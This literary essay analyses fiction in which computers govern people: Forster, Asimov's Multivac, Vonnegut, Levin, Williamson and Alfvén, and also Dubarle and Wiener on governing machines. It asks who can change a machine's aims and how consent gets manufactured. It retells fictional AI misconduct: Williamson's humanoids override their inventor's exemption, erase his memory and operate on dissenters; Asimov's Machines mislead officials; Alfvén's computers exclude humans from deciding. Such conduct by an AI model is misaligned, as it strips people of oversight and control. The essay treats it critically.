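The narrator probably excuses the Committee too readily by comparing it to kings. A king who signs a mobilisation order does contribute to a war, and a Committee that refused to abolish respirators might at least have delayed the change. The pressure is also less mysterious than the narrator suggests. Vashti dislikes direct experience and tells her friends so, and they agree. Millions of people with the same mild dislike could close off the surface without any of them intending to seal humanity underground.

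### A machine that need not want anything

Forster's people can't persuade their Machine or bargain with it because, as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't want anything and can't change what it does in pursuit of a goal. Asimov's planning Machines do have an aim, so Byerley could at least try to persuade one of them that it has misjudged what is good for humanity.

Some passages suggest that the Machine has a will of its own. Kuno says that it is the only thing that really lives underground, and that it would let people die if it could work without them. The narrator says that Kuno's was not a type the Machine "desired to hand on". Seegert cites the critic Gorman Beauchamp, who reads the Machine as a force that has become an autonomous agent and calls its hold on people "sovereignty through dependency".

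But it was a committee that refused to let Kuno be a father. The worms are the most frightening sign that the Machine has a will, yet they also carry off the brushwood, the ferns and everything else in the hollow that will move, so they could simply be clearing up around a leak. And when the Machine starts to fail, it does nothing unusual to save itself. Forster's plot works whether or not the Machine has a mind. So does Beauchamp's phrase, because people depend on the Machine for air either way.

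### Why nobody mends the Mending Apparatus

The first fault Vashti notices is a gasping sigh in her symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. When nothing happens, she threatens to go to the Central Committee. But the Central Committee takes no personal complaints, so she must send her complaint about the Committee of the Mending Apparatus through that same committee.

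She then asks whether other people have complained, and the Committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical". An answer could have shown her that faults are appearing everywhere. Instead, each person experiences them as a private nuisance. One of her friends has been hearing a jarring noise and can't tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside her own head. No one outside the Committee can count the faults, and there is no sign that the Committee is counting them.

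After a while people stop minding the defects. Vashti comes to hear the sigh in her music as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and poems with defective rhymes. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) observes that they had already learned to accept "good enough" in everything else. Their patience removes any pressure to make repairs.

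Then one day the beds fail to appear all over the world. People can't get used to going without sleep, so they look for a culprit. They decide that someone is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and in their terror they want him expelled. Their real trouble is that no human being is in charge of the Machine.

The Committee calms people by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer asks everyone to be patient because, he says, the Apparatus has treated them so well in the past, and his audience applauds.

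This confession ought to have frightened them more than the loss of the beds, because every other breakdown is temporary while the Apparatus works. Imagine that ten parts of the Machine break each month and the Apparatus can mend twelve, so no faults accumulate. If wear reduces its capacity to nine, one fault is left over every month, and sooner or later one of those faults will be in the Apparatus itself. Its capacity then drops to eight, two faults are left over each month, and the next failure in the Apparatus is likely to come sooner. The decline speeds up even though parts break no faster than before.

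Only people who understood the Apparatus well enough to mend it by hand could have broken this cycle, and the last of them died long ago. People talk hysterically of a "provisional dictatorship", but a dictator would know no more than the committees did. Someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

### The collapse and the Homeless

The end comes while Vashti is lecturing, when the communication system fails worldwide. Then the hum of the Machine, which she has heard since birth, stops. The silence nearly kills her, and it does kill many thousands of others. Her door works on a simple hinge of its own, so it still opens, and she briefly thinks the Machine has been mended. The tunnel outside is full of people crawling, screaming and pushing one another onto the live rail, so she shuts the door again.

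Light and air fail next. Vashti hits the door switch by accident and finds Kuno in the dark among the dying. He had moved to a room near hers and warned her that the Machine was stopping, but she thought he was joking. He kisses her. An air-ship crashes through the city and breaks it open, and they see scraps of sky before they die.

Kuno's last news is that people still live on the surface. He says he has seen the Homeless, talked to them and loved them, and that they are hiding in the mist and the ferns until civilisation stops. The authorities used Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, as a death penalty, but if Kuno is right, some of the people they expelled learned to live outside the Machine without a successful revolt or reform.

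Seegert suggests that the surface has enough oxygen and that people's lungs have lost the ability to use air the Machine hasn't processed. If so, the Book was wrong about the outer air, and some people might have gone out gradually, with respirators, while the Machine still worked. Forster never says whether their lungs could have recovered.

The evidence for survivors on the surface is thin, since it all comes from Kuno. In his first account, he meets one woman, who dies almost at once. By the end, he says he has known several people, though he has apparently spent the years between in an underground cell. The narrator has also said earlier that exposure kills. Forster probably still expects readers to believe Kuno, who has been right about everything else.

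Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow, and Kuno answers that humanity has learned its lesson. But the people who have just learned it are dying around him, and the Homeless may know only that the Machine's citizens expelled them. Their ignorance will probably protect them better than any lesson, at least for a while, because none of them could rebuild the Machine. They will still get cold and hungry, and their descendants may well start inventing machines to keep themselves warm and fed.

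### Forster's quarrel with Wells

Kohn (1996), in an annotation of *The Machine Stops*, quotes the preface to Forster's collected tales, where Forster called the story "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells". He most likely meant the rational World State of Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905). SF Encyclopedia's *Forster, E M* names that book as the target, though it also compares the story's form to Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895). Forster seems to have borrowed the methods of Wells's gloomy early fiction to attack his more hopeful later work.

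Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, argues that Forster answered Wells's *A Modern Utopia* at almost every level. Wells had proposed making society function like a machine. He also proposed state intervention in the family, euthanasia and the expulsion of offenders, which Forster parodied in the public nurseries, the euthanasia requests and Homelessness. Forster replaced the variety and regular travel that Wells promised with identical rooms and empty air-ships. Flaherty suggests that Forster thought Wells was bad at foreseeing unintended consequences, and so reads the story as a criticism of confident belief in planned progress.

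Wells's optimism came with doubts. The Public Domain Review's *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress* describes his fear that humanity might not keep up its rate of development, and his view that inventions and their long-term effects were almost impossible to predict. Forster was arguing against one of Wells's books, but Wells might have accepted much of the argument.

### What is the story against?

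Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* reports that K. W. Gransden in 1962 called "The Machine Stops" the longest and "most tedious" of Forster's stories. Its reputation has risen since, and readers have found very different warnings in it. March-Russel's *When the Machine Stops* describes how readers took it as a forecast of the World Wide Web in the 1990s and as "lockdown fiction" during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, finds an early form of ecofeminism in its concern about the subjugation of nature.

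Seegert and Jonsson disagree about what has gone wrong. Seegert reads Forster as attacking the replacement of physical contact with contact through machines. Vashti considers herself in touch with thousands of people, yet she recoils when an air-ship attendant puts out a hand to steady her. Seegert doubts that Forster can fully defend the contrast, since the body is also a kind of medium between a person and the world. But on this reading, the main harm is isolation, which the people have suffered since long before anything breaks.

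Jonsson thinks the story's warning against technology has "a misplaced focus". Forster's narrator compares technology to a garment that people should be able to take off at will, but Jonsson objects that humans have depended on tools to survive for far longer than the story's "centuries of wrong". In her view, Forster's people fail because they have adapted themselves to the Machine and shut out the world around it, leaving themselves no way to notice or respond to change.

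Jonsson's account better explains how the people lose control. It explains why giving up respirators matters so much, and why a society with excellent directions can't cope with a problem those directions don't cover. Seegert's account better explains why their lives seem so poor while the Machine is still working. Isolation also plays some part in the collapse, because two neighbours in the same room could have settled whether the noise was in the wall.

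## What is left for presidents and voters, and who decides in their place?

Forster never shows a member of the Central Committee at work, so readers have to guess what the job involves. Later writers showed what presidents, voters and parliamentary staff do while a computer decides the outcome. Some of these writers also suspected that the computer was only a cover for people who made the decisions.

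### The president who reads the speech

In *Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952), a foreign ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, tours the United States about ten years after a great war, guided by Ewing Halyard of the State Department. One stop is Carlsbad Caverns, where President Jonathan Lynn is about to dedicate EPICAC XIV, a computer that fills thirty-one underground chambers.

Before the ceremony, EPICAC is already deciding how many refrigerators, door knobs and pinochle decks America and its customers can have, and what they will cost. It will also decide how many engineers and civil servants the country needs, which IQ scores separate "the useful men from the useless ones", and how many soldiers the country can support and at what pay.

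President Lynn went straight from a three-hour television programme to the White House. He is tall and charming, and he reads aloud a speech that someone else wrote, pronouncing "chaos" as "koze". Halyard, who earns a third as much, wonders what the President does all day and can think of nothing except reading whatever people hand him on state occasions. Then he pictures with horror the time when a President "had had to actually run the country".

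Lynn is still useful, because he reassures people. He tells the audience that he is no scientist, just plain folks, that the machine fills him with reverence, and that the wisest man who ever lived was a worm beside it. An engineer could describe EPICAC more accurately, but engineers built the machines that put most of the audience out of work. Lynn is likeable, elected and no cleverer than his voters, so they can share his awe without feeling looked down on. He is less useful as a target for their anger, since the crowd smashes machines when a revolt comes later in the novel.

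After the speech, the Shah kneels in front of a bank of tubes and asks EPICAC a riddle that his people expect an all-wise god to answer, but it only hums. President Lynn explains that you have to punch in the questions and read the answers off a tape, then, unsure, checks with the chief engineer. Vonnegut is making a joke about false gods, but the scene also shows that someone other than the President puts the questions to EPICAC.

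Halyard credits the planning equally to EPICAC and the National Industrial, Commercial, Communications, Foodstuffs, and Resources Board, whose first director was the father of the novel's hero, Paul Proteus. Machines choose the senior civil servants. Paul runs a large factory in Ilium, New York, but has less to decide than his rank suggests. One group of his welding machines will run for three more days and then stop until headquarters sends an order. Paul will pass the order to his deputy, who will set the controls to make as many refrigerator backs as EPICAC, in Vonnegut's words, "felt the economy could absorb".

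Vonnegut doesn't say whether the Board could reject EPICAC's figures or give the machine a different goal. Lynn is a figurehead either way, but if the Board has that power, the country's real rulers are unelected engineers and managers, not EPICAC.

### The voter as a measuring instrument

In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955, collected in *Robot Dreams*), politicians still win office, but the public no longer votes. In the story's 2008, a computer called Multivac chooses one American, questions him for about three hours, and works out the winner of every election, from the presidency down to a council seat in North Carolina. That year's Voter is Norman Muller, a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana.

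Asimov was exaggerating what a UNIVAC computer did on election night in 1952, when it forecast Dwight Eisenhower's landslide from a small share of the returns. In the story, Muller's father-in-law, Matthew, who is old enough to have voted in the ordinary way, tells his granddaughter how such machines led to Multivac. The early ones compared the first few votes with votes from the same places in previous years. As the machines grew, they needed fewer and fewer votes, and eventually only one.

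The early method is sound. Suppose a party won 40 per cent of the vote in a town at the last election and 50 per cent nationally. If the town now reports 43 per cent, the simplest forecast adds the same three points to the national figure and gets 53. The machine can make a useful forecast from a few votes because it already has data on how this town differs from the country.

A single voter picked at random would tell the machine almost nothing. In an evenly divided country, the usual margin of error for a random poll is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people asked. That is about 3 points either way for 1,000 people, 10 for 100 people and 98 for one person. If the country favours one candidate by 52 to 48, a random voter will name the winner only 52 times in 100.

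So Multivac must have nearly the whole answer before Muller sits down, and can't just be polling one man. Paulson, the technician in charge, tells Muller that the machine needs only to check "certain imponderable attitudes of mind", and that it might ask about garbage disposal or doctors. The economist Tyler Cowen's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) describes these attitudes as social influences that the machine cannot measure for itself. While Muller talks, instruments record his heartbeat, sweat and brain waves so that Multivac can judge how strongly he feels. Afterwards, the only question he can remember is what he thinks of the price of eggs.

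Asimov gives no formula, but suppose Multivac has already calculated that the governing party will get 53 per cent, minus 0.4 points for each point of public worry about prices on a scale from 0 to 10. If Muller's reaction to the question about eggs puts worry at 5, the party gets 51 per cent and stays in power. If it puts worry at 8, the party gets 49.8 per cent and loses. Paulson's sample questions don't include which party Muller prefers, and his preference wouldn't affect the result in this example.

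Muller is closer to a thermometer than to a voter. A thermometer can be wrong about a temperature that already exists, whereas a vote helps create the result, even if the voter is in a silly mood. Matthew complains that he might want to "vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it". Multivac might predict that some people would do this and adjust for them, but Matthew still wouldn't have cast a vote.

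An ordinary count also exposes bad forecasts. In 1948 the Gallup poll predicted that Harry Truman would lose the presidential election, and the count showed that he had won. In Muller's America, an equally wrong forecast would become the result.

Multivac's defenders could reply that a good measurement covers everyone, including people who would never have voted. Only men between twenty and sixty can be the Voter, though the machine may hold data on everyone else. Politicians still have to please the public, and Matthew grumbles that they campaign more than ever because they don't know where the Voter will be. Multivac takes over the choice of president, but nothing in the story suggests that the winners then take orders from it or that the president loses any powers.

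But nobody outside can tell whether the measurement is accurate. Multivac picks the man whose answers will correct its estimate, and he must sign a promise not to reveal the questions or his replies. Paulson says the secrecy protects the men who service the machine from outside pressure. That reason is worrying, because pressuring them would only be useful if they could affect the result.

Besides supplying data, the Voter takes the blame. Muller's wife tells him everyone knows the responsibility is Multivac's. He reminds her of the 1988 election, which a man named Ridgely won with extravagant promises and racist talk. People still curse the "MacComber vote", named after the truck farmer Multivac questioned that year.

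Muller has no real choice about serving, and agents confine him to his house beforehand, but he comes out proud. Rudy Hertz, an old machinist in Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, feels a similar pride. Years before the story opens, Paul Proteus recorded Rudy's movements on tape so that lathes could repeat them without him. Rudy was pleased that the engineers had chosen him out of thousands. The tape from that afternoon could run as many lathes as Paul liked, so nobody needed Rudy again.

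### Prime ministers without a pulse

In Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025), machines hold the title as well as the power. Much of Europe has adopted AI prime ministers, and everyone knows they are machines, unlike Eto Demerzel, the first minister in Asimov's later novels, who is a robot passing for a man. According to a reader's summary on books.solarpunk.moe, the AI prime ministers have "rationalised" decisions and turned parliaments into rubber stamps.

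According to SciFi Mind's *Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler*, this rationalization is supposed to meet people's needs, remove the extremes of wealth and poverty, and repair environmental damage. The AIs find solutions that human minds can't grasp, or that competing politicians could never carry out. Speculiction (2025) reports that they limit energy use, food consumption and commercial activity.

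Elected governments dread decisions like these because voters punish whoever rations their food. With an AI prime minister, members of parliament can blame the calculation. Doctorow (2025), a novelist writing about the book, says the AIs purport to solve political problems with neutral mathematics. The mathematics can be neutral only after somebody has decided how much one family's heating matters compared with another family's dinner, or with a forest. A parliament that treats the whole question as arithmetic hands the AI that decision as well as the calculation.

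Nurlan is a parliamentary staffer in a small republic that has just installed its AI. According to SciFi Mind, the machine starts doubling the price of energy every few minutes, and a huge mob storms the government building with Nurlan inside. Reports arrive that AIs in other countries are failing too. Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* (2025) adds that Nurlan's attempt to save the republic "goes terribly awry".

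The veto that a rubber-stamp parliament keeps on paper is not much protection against a machine that resets prices every few minutes, because members have to assemble, understand a fault and agree what to do before they can use it. If electricity cost ten cents a unit and a fault doubled the price every five minutes, a unit would cost about $410 after an hour.

Members of a parliament may not know whether their veto works. A parliament that has approved 500 proposals in a row has the same record whether it judged each one carefully or lost the ability to refuse years ago. It would learn more by rejecting a proposal occasionally.

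The critic in Strange Horizons focuses on the people who adopted the system, describing Western countries that deferred to hype about an AI supposedly able to govern better. On this reading, the mistake came well before the energy prices moved. The Quill to Live's *Where The Axe Is Buried* (2025) notes that most of Europe's core had already adopted its AIs when the republic followed. A small country could easily have taken its neighbours' confidence as evidence that the AIs governed well.

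In *Where the Axe Is Buried*, Nayler contrasts the AI-run countries with the Federation, whose dictator Publishers Weekly compares to Vladimir Putin. He avoids death by moving his mind into new bodies. According to Speculiction, the regime stages an election at the end of each term, and a "new" president takes over with the same mind as the old one. The Federation's voters have as little say as Norman Muller's neighbours in Asimov's "Franchise", but a human arranged this, so a meaningless election is poor evidence that a machine is in charge.

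### A friar imagines the governing machine

The possibility that people might rule through the machine came up before any of these books appeared. Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) was a French friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. On 28 December 1948 he published an article in *Le Monde* about the coming "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. The article introduced French readers to *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that the book had been out for only about two months and that hardly any computers were working anywhere in the world.

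Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints Dubarle's article, which begins with machines that already existed or seemed close. Anti-aircraft equipment could predict where a pilot who knew he was under fire would probably fly next, and a chess machine that beat the average player looked feasible. Dubarle suggests that a larger machine might collect facts about production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out what would probably happen under each policy. It might eventually cover every political decision in a country, or on the planet.

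He then borrows from game theory, John von Neumann's mathematical study of how players with different interests choose their moves. The governing machine would make the state the best-informed player on every question and the only one able to co-ordinate all the moves. The state could then, without violence, make any other player choose between near-immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan.

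Suppose a mill owner would make a profit of 5 by following the plan and 8 by ignoring it. The state foresees this and shifts its orders and credit elsewhere, so that ignoring the plan would now bring a loss of 10. The owner is still free to ignore the plan. Eighteen months after Dubarle's article, Asimov published a story in which Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant in much the same way.

Dubarle doubts that anyone will build the machine soon. Players in the human game keep changing its rules, partly in reaction to the latest result, and he gives Gallup's failure with Truman as an example. He thinks the predictions could be stable in only two situations. Most people might be so unaware of what was happening that informed players could exploit them and keep them unaware. Or most people might willingly leave everything to one or a few leaders, whose arbitrary privileges would keep the game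 steady. He warns of a vast world city where the masses' "statistical happiness" depends on deliberate injustice, a place worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener discussed the article in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He said the governing machine did not frighten him by itself, because it had almost none of a person's independent purpose and was far too crude to take control of humanity. He thought the real danger was that one person or a small group would use such machines to tighten their control over everyone else. Even without computers, leaders might also govern by methods so narrow and indifferent to human possibilities that a machine could have produced them. Wiener argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs is already a kind of machine.

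This corrects Dubarle less than it seems to, because his article already has informed players keeping the masses uninformed. Dubarle and Wiener differ mainly over the machine. Dubarle treats building a competent one as a hard problem that somebody might solve, while Wiener thinks the prospect distracts people from what their leaders are doing. Triclot's *Has the cyber-world become a reality?* lists "governing machines are an illusion" among the principles that Wiener might have laid down.

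Wiener was confident partly because the machines of 1950 were crude, and that reason has dated badly. His worry about people has lasted better, since a small group could do even more with a capable machine than with a crude one. But his reply is little help if the machine stops serving them.

*Le Monde* returned to the subject of governing machines in 1980, in an article by Lucien Kalfon that Pièces et main d’œuvre also reprint. Kalfon, who had trained at the French state's school for senior officials, argued that computers only answer questions, and that human beings always devise and ask them. In his view, people who use the machine's lack of responsibility as an excuse are giving up their freedom.

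Asimov had already made a comedy out of this in "Jokester" (1956). Only about a dozen people in the world, the Grand Masters, can think of useful questions for Multivac. The government official responsible for them calls himself "just an innocent politician", and he has no way to stop a Grand Master's questions or judge their value. The Grand Master in the story uses this power to find out where jokes come from, though the Grand Masters might have used it to run the world.

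### Programmers under the mountain

Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970) comes closest to the arrangement Wiener feared. UniComp, or Uni, a computer under the Alps, runs the whole world. People touch their bracelets to a scanner before they enter a building or take anything from a store, and Uni grants or refuses the request. It also assigns their jobs and decides whether they may marry and have children. Monthly injections keep them healthy and docile.

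The hero, Chip, gets his injections reduced, escapes, and returns with a small group to blow Uni up. Inside the mountain they find the programmers, who live in luxury and take no sedating drugs. Their leader is Wei, a revered founder of this society, whom everyone outside believes dead. One of Chip's companions has been working for the programmers all along. The programmers treat an attack on Uni as an entrance exam and offer a place to anyone clever enough to reach them. Chip accepts, waits for his chance, and destroys the computer.

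Levin's novel reverses the arrangement in *Player Piano*, where a smiling man is the figurehead for a computer. Here the computer, Uni, is the figurehead for the men and women who program it, and it serves them better than a human could. If an official refuses to let a couple have a child, they may suspect favouritism or spite and look for someone to complain to. When the refusal comes from Uni, no person seems to have made the decision. The programmers also neutralise the people most likely to discover them by giving them jobs.

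Billions of bracelet requests come in each day, more than a few programmers could handle, so the computer, Uni, settles nearly all of them without help. It has effective authority over each request, while Wei decides what the requests are supposed to achieve.

### The machine that got the credit

"The Machine That Won the War" (1961), another Multivac story that Asimov included in *Robot Dreams*, leaves the computer with hardly any power. Earth has just won a long war against the Denebians, and crowds are cheering Multivac, which they believe directed it. Three tired officials are hiding from the celebrations in Multivac's empty corridors.

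John Henderson, the chief programmer, confesses first. Officials had been exaggerating their successes and hiding their failures, so the data he received were worthless. He corrected a few figures by intuition, saw that no disaster followed, and eventually wrote whatever seemed necessary. Max Jablonsky, who interpreted Multivac's answers, says it made no difference because the machine wasn't working properly. His good technicians had left for other duties and he couldn't trust the spare parts, so he had been adjusting the answers by intuition too. Lamar Swift, the head of the Solar Federation, then admits that he never relied much on the reports. He made his hardest decisions by tossing a coin.

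In this story the machine is the figurehead. Henderson says that only faith in Multivac kept up public morale, and the machine got the credit afterwards. The officials had real power but felt they had to hide it, even from one another.

It isn't clear how much power the men had, though. Swift made the hardest decisions by tossing a coin, so Henderson's inventions and Jablonsky's corrections could affect those decisions only by shaping the two options he chose between. If ten such decisions settled the war and each had one right answer, a coin would get all ten right once in 1,024 wars. Either Swift was extremely lucky or his decisions mattered less than he thought. The story leaves open the possibility that neither the machine nor the men controlled the war, though Asimov probably wanted only a neat last line.

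The deception lasted because Jablonsky, the person best placed to notice it, ignored three separate reports that someone was using one of Multivac's smaller computers without permission. Henderson was using it to prepare false data. Jablonsky saw no reason to investigate, since he already knew that the results were useless. An investigation might also have exposed his own tampering.

### Two questions for any governing machine

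Most of these arrangements would look much the same to an ordinary citizen. A decision arrives, an official may sign it, and people say the computer worked it out. It is more useful to ask who can change the machine's aims, and who would notice if they did. Asking who signed the decision, or even who did the calculation, doesn't help much.

A machine's aim is the result it works toward, as distinct from any single answer it gives. Ching can reject an answer in Shanghai, but on Susan Calvin's theory the Machine would allow for this and still bring about the result it was working toward. If Wei changed Uni's aim by telling it to give more weight to obedience and less to health, its answers would change worldwide the next morning.

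| Story | What the visible office or machine does | Who can change the machine's aims | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Co-ordinators pass on advice and keep up appearances | Apparently nobody | Perhaps Susan Calvin, who is guessing |
| *Player Piano* | The President reassures the public | Possibly the planning Board | Probably the engineers, but not the President |
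| "Franchise" | The Voter supplies data and takes the blame | Possibly the staff who service Multivac | Perhaps the same staff, since there is no count to check |
| *Where the Axe Is Buried* | Parliaments hold a veto they don't use | Parliaments in law, but perhaps nobody in practice | Everyone, once energy prices start doubling |
| *This Perfect Day* | The computer hides the programmers | Wei and the programmers | The programmers, and rebels who reach them |
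| "The Machine That Won the War" | Multivac reassures the public and takes the credit | The officials, though they override its answers instead | Nobody, until the officials confess |

If people outside the ruling group can see the machine's aims change and know who changed them, the machine is a powerful tool of ordinary politics, and voters know whom to vote out. If a few people can change the aims without anyone else noticing, they are the rulers, even if the computer appears to be in charge. If nobody can change the aims, the machine has effective authority, even if it has no wishes of its own. This is the case with Forster's Machine, whose Central Committee had no secret to confess.

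People can have an official overseer and free speech and still not rule. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the board chairman who is supposed to keep watch over Multivac receives its report but isn't expected to read it, because no human being could. In "The Life and Times of Multivac", which Creative Computing reprinted in 1976, the computer lets a Congress discuss anything it likes because talk changes nothing.

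Who decides can also change over time without a handover that people would recognise. Wei knows how to alter Uni's aims because he helped to create the system. Programmers who joined later might learn only the settings they needed, and their successors might learn fewer still. After enough generations, the programmers would still live in luxury under the mountain but would have about as little control over Uni as Forster's committees had over the Machine.

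The people in charge could test how much power they have by secretly making a small change. In *Player Piano*, the Board could tell EPICAC to give a little more weight to keeping people in work, then watch the orders that reach Ilium. If the orders stayed the same, the Board would learn that it was a figurehead too. If they changed and neither Paul Proteus nor anyone across the river in Homestead noticed, the Board would learn how easily it could make another secret change for a worse reason.

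## Do the people in these stories agree to be ruled?

A machine with effective authority could still rule by consent. The machines in these stories get that authority in three main ways. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), householders sign a contract in exchange for robot servants. Hannes Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) describes a long series of public decisions, most of which look sensible at the time. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", authority rests only on habit, since Vashti was born under the Machine and has never thought of it as something she could accept or refuse.

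To judge whether people agreed to each handover, it helps to ask whether they knew what they were agreeing to, could refuse, and could change their minds later. It also helps to ask whether the people born afterwards agreed, because the machines outlive everyone who first accepted them.

### A free trial in Two Rivers

Williamson's story came out in 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, which published "The Evitable Conflict" about three years later. Moskowitz reprinted Williamson's story in *Doorway Into Time*. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. He finds a new rival agency selling small black robots called humanoids. The sign in its window displays their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on a distant planet controls them all.

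The humanoids offer every home a free trial, but customers must sign over their property to get the full service. One humanoid brings Underhill the form and calls it "merely a legal formality". It also tells him that he may consult his own lawyer, that human business is no longer necessary, and that he has "no choice, really".

This is franker than anything Asimov's Machines tell Byerley, but nobody tells customers which part of the Prime Directive comes first. A person who reads the word "obey" would expect to be able to order the machine out of the house. When Underhill finds one in his kitchen, he orders it to leave. It answers that his wife, Aurora, has accepted the trial, and that it can leave only if she asks.

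Aurora's consent is real but limited, because she doesn't know what will come later. She is delighted with the humanoid, which in one day has cleaned the house, cooked, done her hair and given her daughter a music lesson. But to protect people from harm, the humanoids forbid kitchen knives, sewing needles, driving, sweets, and novels about unhappy people. The new doors have no knobs, so the family has to wait for a humanoid to open them. Eventually Aurora asks Underhill, in tears, whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. The one standing at his elbow replies that it serves all men "forever". The free trial has become permanent, though Underhill still hasn't signed a contract.

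Underhill can refuse to sign, but his neighbours' choices make his refusal almost useless. One of his salesmen quits because his own humanoid says he needn't work any more. A customer returns her android for a refund. The bank stops lending to him, and soon has humanoids at its desks. If he had to sell ten androids a month to cover his debts, and the town normally bought twelve, three customers could ruin him by choosing humanoids for their own kitchens, even if the other nine still preferred androids. In the story, a court whose judges have humanoid assistants takes his business within days, though it leaves him his house and car.

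Aurora's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He gave himself an exemption: they could not touch him or enter his rooms unless he asked. When he saw how miserable they had made people and tried to change the Prime Directive, they ignored the exemption and put him off the planet. Underhill helps him build a weapon against the central brain, but the humanoids have known about it all along and it fails. Sledge collapses, and the humanoids now honour the exemption by refusing to help him. He gives it up only then, whispering "I do" when a humanoid asks whether he wishes to accept their total service.

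No one else in the story gives such explicit consent, and Sledge gives it while struggling to breathe. The next day he is in hospital with a bandaged head. He has no memory of having invented anything and thinks whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job. The humanoids say they removed a tumour, but Underhill is sure they removed the memory.

Operations like this make anyone's agreement worthless as evidence. Sledge had learned years earlier that the humanoids were using surgery, drugs and hypnosis on people who were unhappy under the Prime Directive. If 900 people in a town of 1,000 like the humanoids, and the humanoids operate on the other 100, approval rises from 90 to 100 per cent without anyone being persuaded. Fear inflates approval further. On the drive home from the hospital, Underhill says he is perfectly happy so that the humanoids won't operate on him.

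The humanoids also treat dissent as evidence of poor judgment, so they would consider anyone who tries to refuse their service incompetent to make that choice. One of them tells Underhill that he lacks "discrimination of good and evil", and that his attempt to break the Prime Directive proves it.

### A government approves its own abolition

Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1970, published his book under the name Olof Johannesson. The Nobel Prize Museum's *Space Waves and a Tale* describes it as a satire. It is written as a history from the far future, and SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* leaves open whether the historian is a computer or a human. The narrator thinks the purpose of evolution was to produce computers, so readers hear about every decision from someone who approves of the result.

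The narrator relies heavily on a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", according to which organising a changing society is too hard for human brains, even many working together. The narrator compares this with weather forecasting before computers. People could write down equations for the weather three days ahead, but solving them took more than three days. In the same way, governments need at least five years to notice a change in society and another five to act, and by then their measures usually do more harm than good.

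The replacements happen in roughly this order.

| Who loses the work | The narrator's reason | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers and clerks | Computers are faster and make fewer mistakes | New jobs in maintenance and programming |
| Company managers | They only pick the option with the highest predicted profit, and a computer can do that | Business trips and public relations |
| Teachers | Anyone can get any fact from a central library at once | The right to learn anything, or nothing |
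| Judges and lawyers | Laws change too fast to print, and nobody can accuse a computer of taking sides | A right of appeal if the computer made an error |
| Doctors and nurses | Some patients die through their carelessness | Soothing music during treatment |
| The government | It acts about ten years too late | Speeches, and a signature on every mile of computer tape |
| Elected members of parliament | Electing a few people gives them more power than everyone else | A vote on every proposal, for every citizen |
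| Maintenance staff and computer engineers | People panic, and some of them want power | Food, comfort and spare time |

The early steps pass the test quite well. A computer races a hundred accountants with calculating machines and finishes before they are halfway through. People check its answer and find it correct, while the accountants get theirs wrong. Anyone who then gives a computer the bookkeeping knows what they are getting, and can take the work back as long as trained clerks remain.

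Managers understand less of what they are accepting, because the computer's calculations are too complicated for them to check. At first they let it choose for them only while they are away. Later it proposes the options as well. No single change gives the computer control of the company, but by the end managers have little to do except travel and entertain.

The government hardly decides to give up power. Technicians propose a new computer to reorganise the administration, and the ministers approve it without seeing from the wiring diagram that it will replace them. When they find out, none of them knows how to program it. The narrator says the technicians never had the chance to explain the scheme in detail. Perhaps nobody lied, since the ministers had the plan in front of them, but they understood it no better than Aurora understood the Prime Directive. They become figureheads for a gilded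 "Government Machine" with a crown on top, which soon becomes an empty shell as other computers take over its work.

Convicts have a similar problem with their right of appeal. They can see all the records of their trial and need to find only one indefensible error, but the records are on tapes that run for miles. Punched paper tape commonly holds ten characters to the inch, or 633,600 to the mile. A prisoner who checked one character a second for eight hours a day would need 22 days to check one mile, assuming he could understand it.

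Parliament then grows until every citizen is a member. Computers prepare the proposals and list the one they consider best as No. 1. Citizens who don't want to bother voting can fit an "automatic voter", which always supports No. 1. They can switch it off at any time without penalty.

Any one person can withdraw this consent, but the public as a whole would find it much harder. If 60 per cent of citizens leave the device on, No. 1 passes even if everyone else votes against it. Opponents would have to persuade more than a sixth of those people to switch off for the same vote, and they would have trouble being heard, because speeches go out on many channels at once. Even if they succeeded, the computers would have prepared the alternative too. Alfvén never describes a vote that No. 1 loses.

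The theorem also becomes truer as people act on it. The narrator reports that society develops much faster once the government has gone. A government that needs ten years to respond can just about cope if conditions change every twenty years. If computers cause conditions to change every five years, the government will always respond too late, and people who once had good reason to keep power in human hands now have good reason to give it up.

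Then the worldwide computer network fails, and most of the population dies within a year. The survivors slowly rebuild and get the old computers working again. They come to believe, without proof, that rival officials wrecked the network by fighting over it. To prevent another disaster, they let computers maintain themselves and eventually build new ones, and they exclude people from organising society. At the end of the book, supercomputers are working out whether society can afford to keep human beings, and nobody has consulted the people.

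### The man asleep on the ship

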